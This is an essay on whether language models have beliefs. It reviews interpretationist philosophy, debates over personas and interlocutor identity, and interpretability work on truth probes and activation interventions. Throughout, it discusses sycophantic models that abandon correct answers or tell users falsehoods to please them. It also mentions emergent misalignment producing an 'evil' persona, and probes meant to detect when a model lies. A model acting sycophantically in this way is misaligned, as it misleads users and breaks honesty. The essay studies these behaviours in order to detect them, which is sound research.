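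A bibliotechnist can still hold that a model's text means something, because copies inherit meaning from their originals. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, even though nobody intended to copy it. To explain how language models can also write new sentences that have meaning, Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that swaps the names in a sentence for others. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the words come from meaningful originals and the program preserves the grammar. A program that picked single words at random could print the same sentence only by luck, as wind might blow sand into the shape of a sentence.

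They argue that modern models resemble the name-replacing program. Such models are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible, since they nearly always write text that someone could understand, and would write gibberish if developers had trained them on gibberish.

### Naming something new

Inheritance explains how old words can appear in new sentences, but it doesn't explain new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for them and give some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, yet if GPT-4 did the task properly, nobody in its training text had used that name for him. In their other, clearer example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters,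 names the parts and describes the picture using those names. No earlier text can have referred to the parts, because they did not exist until the model drew them.

A bibliotechnist might say that the new names borrow their reference from some person's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The raters who gave feedback in training. But models that have had no such feedback can probably do these tasks too.
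- The developers, who might intend the model's words to have their usual meanings, as a thermometer's maker intends its numbers to stand for temperatures. But one team could build a model as a chatbot and another could build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the new names referred to something only in the first team's model.
- The user who asks for a new name. But a program that writes random prompts might happen to make the same request.
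- The reader. In Cappelen and Dever's earlier theory, what a text means depends on what an interpreter could come to know from it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising of the four, but think it covers too much. Suppose a kind of frog evolved to make a croak that sounds like "rain" only on nights before rain. We could learn about the weather from the croak, but it wouldn't be a word.

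On a standard theory of names, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. If GPT-4 has intentions, "Marion Starlight" can refer to Robespierre in the ordinary way. An interpretationist can accept that GPT-4 has intentions if attributing them explains its behavior well, even if GPT-4 is neither conscious nor intelligent. *Deflating Deflationism* reaches a similar position by treating everyday practice as a good but defeasible reason to attribute beliefs and desires, though not consciousness, to models.

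Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that new names provide some evidence of intentions. They have some sympathy with the reply that these names don't refer to anything, although accepting it means denying that an apparently meaningful text is meaningful.

Whether GPT-4 meant Robespierre also depends on how consistently it would name him. Saint-Just and Couthon sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. Someone could rerun the conversation from the same point twenty times and ask who Marion Starlight is. If GPT-4 named Robespierre every time, an interpreter could reasonably say it had him in mind. If it named each of the three men several times, there would be little reason to say it had chosen any of them.

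A truthful and a sycophantic model could both intend the made-up name "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, so the ability to coin a name doesn't tell them apart. If the user wrongly guessed that Marion Starlight was Danton, the truthful model would say no, but the sycophantic one might say yes. An interpreter would then have to decide whether the sycophantic model had changed what the name referred to or had told the user something false.

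### How much inconsistency is too much?

Lederman and Mahowald judge an interpretation by whether its predictions are mostly correct (accuracy), cover many different circumstances (power) and are easy to derive (tractability). Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is tractable but has no power, since we can't tell when an apple wants to fall except by watching it. Attributing beliefs to the chatbot ELIZA fails instead because we can predict its mistakes better by knowing about its canned replies.

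They apply these criteria to a model that has just read that Lu is a professor of French history. Asked about Lu, it might say that Lu teaches, does research and reads French. It is much easier to explain these answers by saying that the model believes Lu is a French history professor than by tracing them to its training data and weights. This kind of explanation still works when an answer is false. If the model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it helps us predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

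If the model's further answers about Lu contradicted one another badly enough, we would have no reason to attribute beliefs about Lu to it. If its answers were this contradictory on every subject, interpretationists would say it had no beliefs at all. But it could still have beliefs if they failed to explain some of its behavior, just as people's beliefs don't explain why they shiver or make slips of the tongue.

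Sycophancy makes consistency harder to judge, because answers that contradict one another can still follow a rule. Suppose we ask a chatbot 100 yes-or-no questions twice each, in separate conversations, with the user favoring "yes" in one and "no" in the other. On 60 questions it gives the same answer both times, and on the other 40 it agrees with the user both times. If we attribute a fixed belief to it on every question and assume it always states that belief, we can predict at most 160 of the 200 answers, namely both answers to each of the 60 questions and one answer to each of the other 40. If we instead assume it always agrees with the user, we predict 140, namely both answers to each of the 40 and one answer to each of the 60.

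Both interpretations have some merit, but neither is very good. A mixed interpretation would be better, as with the chatbot that followed its evaluator only on politics, but only if we could say in advance on which subjects the chatbot defers. Otherwise, it would have no more power than the interpretation about the apple.

### Evidence from games

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) distinguish two requirements for having beliefs: internal states that represent the world, and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have such internal states, but inconclusive evidence that the models have stable dispositions to act.

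Some of the evidence for representation comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or describing the board. They then trained probes, which are small separate models, to tell from the language model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. An Othello game can begin with any of four moves. When the researchers left all the games that began with one of them out of training, the model did equally well in those games, which it could not have memorized.

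But a model can represent a game board without wanting to win. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that interpretationists define belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. An interpretationist therefore needs evidence that a model acts toward goals before attributing beliefs to it.

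One objection is that a language model can't do much, because it only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models already control robotic arms, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite an experiment in which Mei and colleagues had the models behind ChatGPT play games such as the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal.

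The models' choices depended on which role they had played before. After playing the responder, GPT-3 made more generous proposals, while GPT-4's proposals did not change. After playing the proposer, GPT-4 asked for a smaller share as responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think such adjustments suggest that models can use game theory when dealing with other agents.

The same results could instead be evidence of instability. A player who has been on the other side of a bargain may have learned something about it, and could reasonably adjust its offers. But a system that is easily swayed by any earlier text would also change its offers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could put irrelevant text before the game and see whether the offers change as much. Goldstein and Levinstein propose research of this kind, on how much a model's strategies in games change when the prompt does.

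Newer systems that write software give an interpreter much more to work with. They break a large task into parts, write and test code across several files, and revise their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes that a certain file contains an error and wants the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein call this evidence striking, but give three reasons for caution:

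- The user sets the agent's goals, so the desires we attribute to it may only repeat its instructions.
- Each session starts afresh, so the agent does not build up a lasting set of beliefs. An agent that kept its own notes from one session to the next would partly escape this objection.
- Pretraining, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all shape what it does, and nothing clearly ranks them. Its apparent goals may be a patchwork.

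The first reason seems the weakest, since an employee can still pursue a goal that a manager chose. The third is the most relevant to sycophancy. In such a patchwork, one source might lead to true answers and another to agreeable ones, and the wording of the question could determine which prevails.

### Two replies to instability

Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies, without fully endorsing either. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent. On this view, the agent that plays chess with you on Tuesday wants to beat you and has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote for you on Monday. This difference doesn't make either agent unstable, because the desires belong to different agents.

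The other reply is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says whatever serves this goal in each conversation. It would then often say things it doesn't believe. On this reply, its changing answers are evidence that it is lying, rather than that it has no beliefs.

The second reply treats sycophancy as a reason to attribute a mind, since a good flatterer has to be consistent about what its listeners want. But changing answers alone do not show that consistency. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, asking only "are you sure?" flipped nearly half of a model's answers, although the user had not said which answer would please. Giving up a correct answer may displease a user who only wanted reassurance. An investigator would have to show that the changes depend more on what users want than on irrelevant features of the wording.

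Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, observes that a model's apparent beliefs invert at once if a user tells it to act as a villain. Congdon allows that a few preferences persist across contexts, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare, but thinks they are rare. Congdon argues that if a single prompt can reverse a belief, we are describing a context-dependent prediction rather than a psychological state.

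Recent experiments suggest that many of these changes are orderly. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews work on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave like a broadly coherent "evil" character in unrelated conversations. Other researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to such characters. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) cites work by Lu and colleagues on "persona drift", in which a model gradually moves away from its usual assistant character during a conversation.

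If a model's behavior varied randomly, an interpreter would have nothing to interpret. If the model instead moves between coherent characters, its behavior may be hard to interpret as a whole but easy to interpret one character at a time. So whether it is consistent enough depends partly on whether we are interpreting the model as a whole or one of its characters.

### The model, the machine or the conversation

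In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory. He attributes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to this entity. These states are defined by how the entity's behavior can be interpreted, whether or not they are real beliefs and desires. He reaches this proposal by rejecting simpler candidates, for reasons that Beckmann and Butlin set out.

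The most obvious candidate for interpretation is the trained model, an abstract function defined by its architecture and weights. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. Another candidate is a particular computer running the model, which is a concrete object. But one computer may not process the whole conversation, because a service can handle one message in New York and the next in Texas. One computer can also handle many people's conversations at the same time.

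A better candidate is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines run it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares such an entity to an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may run the cart, but a book you add today is still there tomorrow. But some services switch models during a conversation, for example by sending a difficult question to a slower model. Chalmers therefore identifies the interlocutor with a thread, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. The new instance has the memories that this record provides, so for Chalmers the interlocutor survives the switch.

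The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting interlocutor is an illusion. He argues that only a written record links one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little to carry a mind forward. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more passes between steps. As a model processes each word, it stores intermediate results, and later steps retrieve whichever ones are relevant. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, predicting the word after the 101st draws on a large number of these links:

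8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions = 64,000 links

Each link carries 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin think these links are a reason to favor the virtual instance over Chalmers's thread. Another copy of the same model could recompute the stored results from the written record, but a different model would compute different results.

If a service switches between a truthful model and a sycophantic one during a conversation, then on Chalmers's view you have been talking to one interlocutor whose aim changed. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, you have been talking to two, and each may have been perfectly consistent.

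What we count as the interlocutor also affects what a test of sycophancy measures. A tester who mentions Canberra in one conversation and Sydney in another is talking to two different interlocutors, whether we count by instances or by threads. If the first says "Canberra" and the second says "Sydney", neither has contradicted itself. The comparison is still evidence about dispositions, because both conversations started from the same weights. The second conversation shows what the first interlocutor would probably have said if the tester had mentioned Sydney instead.

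If we divide a system finely enough, however, we can make any behavior look consistent. An entity that gives one answer and then ceases to exist can never contradict itself, but attributing beliefs to it doesn't help us predict anything further. Beckmann and Butlin say that Goldstein and Lederman guard against this by looking for entities whose behavior fits a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Congdon suggests that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single words or pieces of words. This fits how a model computes its output, but leaves an interpreter almost nothing to predict.

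### Characters with minds of their own

Keeling and Street argue that the beliefs belong to the character that a model voices. They rely on Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data. They claim only that their view is plausible if interpretationism is true.

They begin with a case in which characters don't have minds. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who can't stand bards, and Callum plays Cadenza, a bard who answers every question with a philosophical treatise. Callum can predict what the Queen will do from her beliefs and desires, but could never predict it from the activity of Roberta's neurons. Yet we don't need to count the characters as two more minds. We can predict the Queen's behavior just as well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about the Queen. We can also use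 these to predict what happens when the players stop to argue about the rules, which the Queen's desires can't explain.

A chatbot's character would lack a mind for the same reason if something else explained its behavior equally well. The user might be imagining the character, as the stranded Chuck in the film *Cast Away* imagines Wilson, the volleyball he befriends. Keeling and Street reply that if two people separately tried to predict what Wilson would do next, nothing would correct their guesses. But they could check their predictions about whether a chatbot will refuse a request.

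The other possibility is that the model has a mind and plays the character as Roberta plays the Queen. Keeling and Street reject this for two reasons. Several copies of a model, or several different models, may produce one character's lines, so no single mind produces them all. They also cite early evidence from Marks and colleagues (2026) that chatbot models behave much like models that have only had pretraining when they are used outside a conversation between a user and an assistant. They can then respond in a computer data format, and beliefs and desires do little to explain such responses.

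The first reason is weaker than it looks. Keeling and Street also argue that a character survives when one copy of a model replaces another, because exact duplicates would continue the conversation in the same way. If that is enough for a character to persist, it could be enough for a mind that the copies share. The objection still applies when quite different models take turns. The second reason is better, but it depends on how well a common set of beliefs or aims could explain a model's behavior across characters, and there is still little evidence on that.

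Keeling and Street don't credit every character with a mind. If a user types "You are a pirate" and the model produces some pirate phrases, the instruction explains them well enough. They consider a character that no conversation has yet brought out to be only a potential mind. They compare gradual change in a character to a child growing up, but when a prompt suddenly changes a character's whole personality, they think a new character may have replaced the old one. So if a user's insistence turns an honest assistant into a flatterer, we might say either that the assistant gave in or that a different character replaced it.

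### A flatterer voiced by a model that tracks the truth

Suppose a company instructs a model to play Max, an adviser who sincerely thinks the user is right about everything. A user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and Max agrees. When the user says, "Stop playing Max. What is the capital?", the model answers "Canberra". We would naturally say that Max believed Sydney was the capital, while the model had the correct answer all along. These attributions don't conflict, just as Roberta can be fond of bards while playing the Queen, who hates them.

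The two interpretations of a reporter's answers could both be true in the same way, one of the character and the other of the model. Beckmann and Butlin leave room for this, since they think language models might host several minds of different kinds. They also propose two new candidates for such minds, one tied to a persona and a single instance, and the other to a persona and a model. *The Artificial Self* likewise treats the instance, the model and the persona as coherent boundaries for an AI's identity.

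Keeling and Street would resist counting the model as a second mind. They would say that Max is the only believer here, and that the information about Canberra belongs to the machinery that produces him. But their own reason for preferring Roberta's mind to the Queen's can also support counting the model as a second mind. Suppose the same model also plays an honest tutor, who says "Canberra", and a contestant trying to lose a quiz, who names any city except Canberra. Unlike Max's beliefs alone, one stored piece of information combined with the three roles predicts all their answers, including what happens when Max drops the act.

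However, shared information is not enough for shared belief. If beliefs and desires can only be attributed together, the model needs an aim of its own before an interpretationist can say that it believes anything. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model might always aim to please the user. Such an aim would meet this requirement, and it could explain why the model plays Max for one user, the tutor for another and the losing contestant for a third.

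The honest tutor aims at truth, but the model may be voicing him only because this user likes honesty. We could test this by seeing what happens when his honesty annoys the user. If he keeps correcting the user, his own aim predicts his answers. If he starts to agree as soon as the user objects, the model's aim of pleasing the user predicts them better, just as Roberta's wishes predict what happens when she steps out of her role. If he would stay honest whatever anyone said, attributing that aim to the model would not help us predict his answers, and Keeling and Street's preference for fewer minds would count against it.

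A developer who wants truthful answers needs to know whether the flattery comes from the character or the model. If it comes from Max, the developer can replace him with the tutor and get "Canberra" from the same model. If the model itself has learned to believe whatever its evaluators believe, the tutor will sincerely repeat their mistakes. Comparing several characters' answers is one way to tell these cases apart. Researchers have also looked for the correct answer inside models that are giving a sycophantic one.

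## Would Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief find a difference?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, start from what happens inside a system, whereas Dennett, like Cappelen and Dever, starts from what it says and does. They propose four standards that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to varying degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of the state as a belief. If no state in a model comes close, they see little point in saying that the model believes anything.

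### Why look inside?

We can often learn what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain more likely. We can also pay for forecasts under a rule that rewards honesty, such as one based on the Brier score. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of *x* then receives:

1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains

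1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't

Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is 0.7. If she says so, she can expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 dollars. If she exaggerates and says 0.9, she can expect 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75 dollars.

A language model can't receive the money and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein also think a model's behavior is limited evidence because it consists only of text. They wrote before models could carry out long software projects, but the point still holds for a reporter that only answers questions.

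However, researchers have nearly complete access to a model's internals, as Chalmers also noted. They can change any weight or intermediate result and run the model again from the same starting state, which nobody can do with a person.

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, and that the model uses to determine its output. They accept that many theories don't require a believer to have such a mechanism, but they recommend looking for one because of the evidence we happen to have about language models.

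A system trained only to predict text could still contain such a mechanism. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) compare such a system to an investor who cares only about making a profit. The investor needs accurate beliefs about companies to do that, and a model might likewise need to track what is true to predict what people will write. Levinstein and Herrmann consider it an empirical question whether any model does this.

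### How a probe works

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Information flows from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. Researchers record these activations for many true and false sentences, then train a probe to classify each sentence as true or false using only its activation. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to using a brain scan to tell whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

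They illustrate the idea with activations that have only two dimensions instead of thousands. We can put numbers on such an example. Let *t* be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. Let *a* be +2 if the sentence mentions two things that often occur together, such as Paris and France, and −2 if it doesn't. A simple way to build a probe is to subtract the average activation of the false sentences from that of the true ones. If we train on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Poland", we get:

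(1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4)

This pair of numbers is the probe's "truth direction". The probe scores each sentence as 2*t* + 4*a* and classifies it as true if the score is positive:

| Sentence | *t* | *a* | Score | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 2 | 10 | true |
| Paris is in Poland | −1 | −2 | −10 | false |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 2 | 6 | true (wrong) |
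| Paris is not in Poland | 1 | −2 | −6 | false (wrong) |

The probe classifies both training sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly, because it relies mostly on association. If we train it on all four sentences, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the direction becomes (2, 0), and the probe classifies all four correctly. So a probe can fail even when the model represents truth, and high accuracy on its training topic can come mostly from detecting something other than truth.

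### Accuracy

A state meets the accuracy standard if a probe that reads it is right about most statements the model ought to know. One reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain why it performs so well, and true beliefs would help explain that.

Herrmann and Levinstein compare this standard to Davidson's principle of charity. Developers could mislead a model by training it on false text, so Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead, which would be closer to Lewis's version of the principle. They decided against this because testing what a model should have concluded from most of the internet is much harder than testing whether its conclusions are true.

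Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell relied on accuracy in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, including animals and inventions. They trained a small neural network as a probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. It did well, although it couldn't have relied on facts about that subject.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and then tried them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50%. The ranges cover three layers near the end of the model:

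| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein summarize the result for scientific facts as a drop from over 80% to 40–60%. For the probes in the last column, the training data had even included the original version of each negated statement in the test. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably detecting a feature that correlates with truth in simple statements but not in general.

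Adding negations to the training data can remove that feature, but others will remain. To train a probe, researchers need statements they can label with confidence, which excludes most of philosophy, economics and forecasting. For the settled statements that are left, being true coincides with being easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. It may also coincide with being believed by one particular person, such as the evaluator.

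### Coherence

The coherence standard requires that the beliefs we read from a model fit together. If the model gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. Rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the probability. Herrmann and Levinstein also ask for richness, meaning that the method for reading beliefs should work for logical combinations of sentences. If the method works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author", it should also work for the two joined by "and".

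Herrmann and Levinstein give theoretical and practical reasons for requiring coherence. Theories of rational belief usually require it, as do Davidson's and Lewis's theories of interpretation. A measurement that changes with trivial rewording is also unreliable, and if a model's apparent beliefs conflict too much, we can't say what it takes the world to be like.

Coherence has the advantage that we can test it without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements without telling it which of the two is true. If the probe gives the statements probabilities *p* and *q*, its loss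 is:

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

The sum penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1 and a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Answers of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, whereas 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so the method pushes the probe toward certainty even if the model is unsure. Burns and colleagues often reached an accuracy above 80%, but only about 62% on GPT-J, the one model they tested that is built like today's chatbots.

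A probe can also bring this loss to zero by giving every statement without "not" a probability of 1 and every statement with "not" a 0. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to hide this difference. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations, the adjustment failed. At the last layer, their probe gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. Its loss was very low, but its accuracy was 55%.

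Even a better adjustment would leave a deeper difficulty. Take any property *P* that a sentence *x* might have, such as being commonly believed. By the ordinary rules of probability:

Pr(*x* is true and has *P*) + Pr(*x* is false or lacks *P*) = 1

A probe that reads "true and commonly believed" can therefore pass this test as easily as one that reads "true". Requiring the probe to obey all the laws of probability rules out some of these properties, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it falls far short of isolating truth. For example, what is true in a complete and consistent novel obeys the laws of logic just as well as what is true in the real world.

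Richness can sometimes rule out majority opinion. If 60% of people believe *A* and 60% believe *B*, perhaps only 20% believe both, so each claim has majority support but their combination doesn't. This hardly matters on settled questions, because if 98% believe each claim, at least 96% believe both. If the evaluator is a single person with consistent opinions, those opinions pass the test on every question, including those the evaluator gets wrong.

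### Uniformity

To meet the uniformity standard, a model should represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a single method can read it in all of them. If the same probe reads beliefs about cities, numbers and plants, we have some reason to trust it on questions whose answers we don't know.

Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject and still in some sense have beliefs, but we would struggle to find them. The standard also depends on our tools. If researchers had a theory of where to look for each kind of belief, a representation that moved between layers could still count as uniform.

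In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found early evidence on both sides. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" and "*x* is smaller than *y*" had truth directions that pointed opposite ways. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the two shared a direction. In the smaller model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were also opposite in early layers, then became perpendicular, and finally aligned.

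A model might have such a direction because of the way people write. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small language model on text in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. The model first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict what came next. The same process could teach a model to track what a certain kind of writer believes, since a writer's mistakes also tend to appear together.

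### Is there one general truth direction?

Later studies usually report a score called AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onward. But up to layer 10, they ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards, like the probe in the two-dimensional example. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

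This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because their probes failed on the last layers of LLaMA 30b. The difference may come from the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that generalization depends more on the language model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, its probes transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to general-knowledge questions.

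Truth probes did worse on harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored only 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore carried information about whether the longer statements were true, but the probe trained on short lists couldn't detect it. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also turned the truth direction by nearly a right angle. The four models tested were small, with at most 9 billion parameters. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) altered the statements themselves and also found truth probes more fragile than earlier work suggested.

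In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts about fiction and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But nearly all of them failed, scoring about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on every kind of statement, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them.

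Ying and colleagues conclude that general and narrow truth directions coexist. After they removed the general directions from the activations, they could still find others that worked for one kind of statement but performed near chance on the rest. So a model may have a general truth direction even when a probe fails to transfer, because the training data may not have been varied enough to reveal it. But the researchers needed labeled examples of sycophantic lies to find a direction that also covered them, and a developer who has seen only cases where the evaluator is right has no such examples.

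### Use

A probe can extract accurate answers from a model that never uses them. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a man who forecasts stock prices by predicting the opposite of what his uncle, who is always wrong, tells him. The man's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what his uncle says, but the uncle does not believe them, since he buys shares based on his own predictions.

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require that a model tend to use a state to determine its output, in a role appropriate for belief. They suggest testing this by intervening on the state. Suppose someone is about to go out in the rain and asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers could push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state.

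Marks and Tegmark did interventions of this sort. To find where to intervene, they gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced individual activations with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Some of the activations that changed the answer were at the end of the statement, where the model could have gathered information about the whole statement. Next, they took a truth direction from statements about cities and used it to shift these activations for statements about Spanish words.

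They measured the effect by how much more probable the model found "TRUE" than "FALSE":

effect = (gap for false statements after the shift − gap before it) ÷ (gap for true statements − gap for false statements before the shift)

If the average gap is 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.56, then the effect is 1.36 ÷ 1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. Marks and Tegmark obtained 0.85 in the model with 13 billion parameters when they found the direction by subtracting averages and included negated statements. The effect of the reverse change, from true to false, was 0.97. A direction found by logistic regression, another common method, classified the statements about equally well but had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, so two directions can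 be about equally accurate even though the model uses one much less than the other.

For comparison, they also took a direction from text that was unrelated to truth and differed only in how probable its last word was. A probe based on this direction classified true and false statements poorly overall, but it still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. This may be because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable than false ones. So an intervention can change a model's verdicts about truth without acting on a representation of truth.

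Ying and colleagues found a related problem with general directions. They shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along each direction while the model chose between right and wrong answers to factual questions. Most of the narrow directions made the model favor the right answer slightly more, but the general direction made it favor the right answer slightly less. They suggest that the general direction may be only a combination of narrower ones, which are what actually affect the model's answers. If so, one state best meets the uniformity standard and another best meets the use standard, but Herrmann and Levinstein want a single state that meets both.

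### Harding's criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein compare their standards with three criteria from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which concerns how models represent features of language:

- Information: the activations carry information about the feature.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the feature.

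Harding includes the last criterion because we also want to explain mistakes. Suppose BERT, an earlier language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, which makes sense only if BERT has a state that can be wrong about a word's part of speech. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still help a system succeed at a particular task.

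Harding's information criterion corresponds to Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard, and their versions of use are similar. Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant, because any state that tags sentences as true or false can attach the wrong tag. Harding has no criteria that correspond to coherence and uniformity.

The use standard is much easier to test for grammar than for belief. After "People", a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". If researchers change its representation of "People" from plural to singular, "is" should become more probable than "are". To test the standard for belief, we would need to know much more about what the model is trying to do.

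The same difficulty affects the two reporters. For Harding, a system uses information if removing it makes the system do worse at its task, and the researcher chooses how to score the task. If we score answers by whether they are true, removing the truthful reporter's estimate of the truth would lower its score. If we score them by whether the evaluator accepts them, removing the sycophantic reporter's estimate of the evaluator's opinion would lower its score. The two scores are the same as long as the evaluator is right about every question in the test.

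Harding also points out that one set of activations can carry information about several features, so intervening on one feature may disturb another. Suppose that a reporter represents truth along the direction (1, 0) and the evaluator's opinion along (0.8, 0.6). Moving the activation 2 units along the truth direction also moves it 1.6 units along the opinion direction. If the answer changes, we can't tell which change caused it. Moving the activation along (0.6, −0.8) would change the truth reading but not the opinion reading, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. However, we can choose this direction only if we have already found both representations.

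### Truth or the evaluator's opinion?

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from being commonly believed, because all their statements were simple and uncontroversial. To separate the two, researchers need statements on which they diverge. The table gives the verdict that a probe would reach on four kinds of statement, depending on what it reads:

| What the probe reads | True, and the evaluator accepts it | True, but the evaluator rejects it | False, but the evaluator accepts it | False, and the evaluator rejects it |
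|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | no | no |
| The evaluator's opinion | yes | no | yes | no |
| Truth and acceptance together | yes | no | no | no |
| Either truth or acceptance | yes | yes | yes | no |

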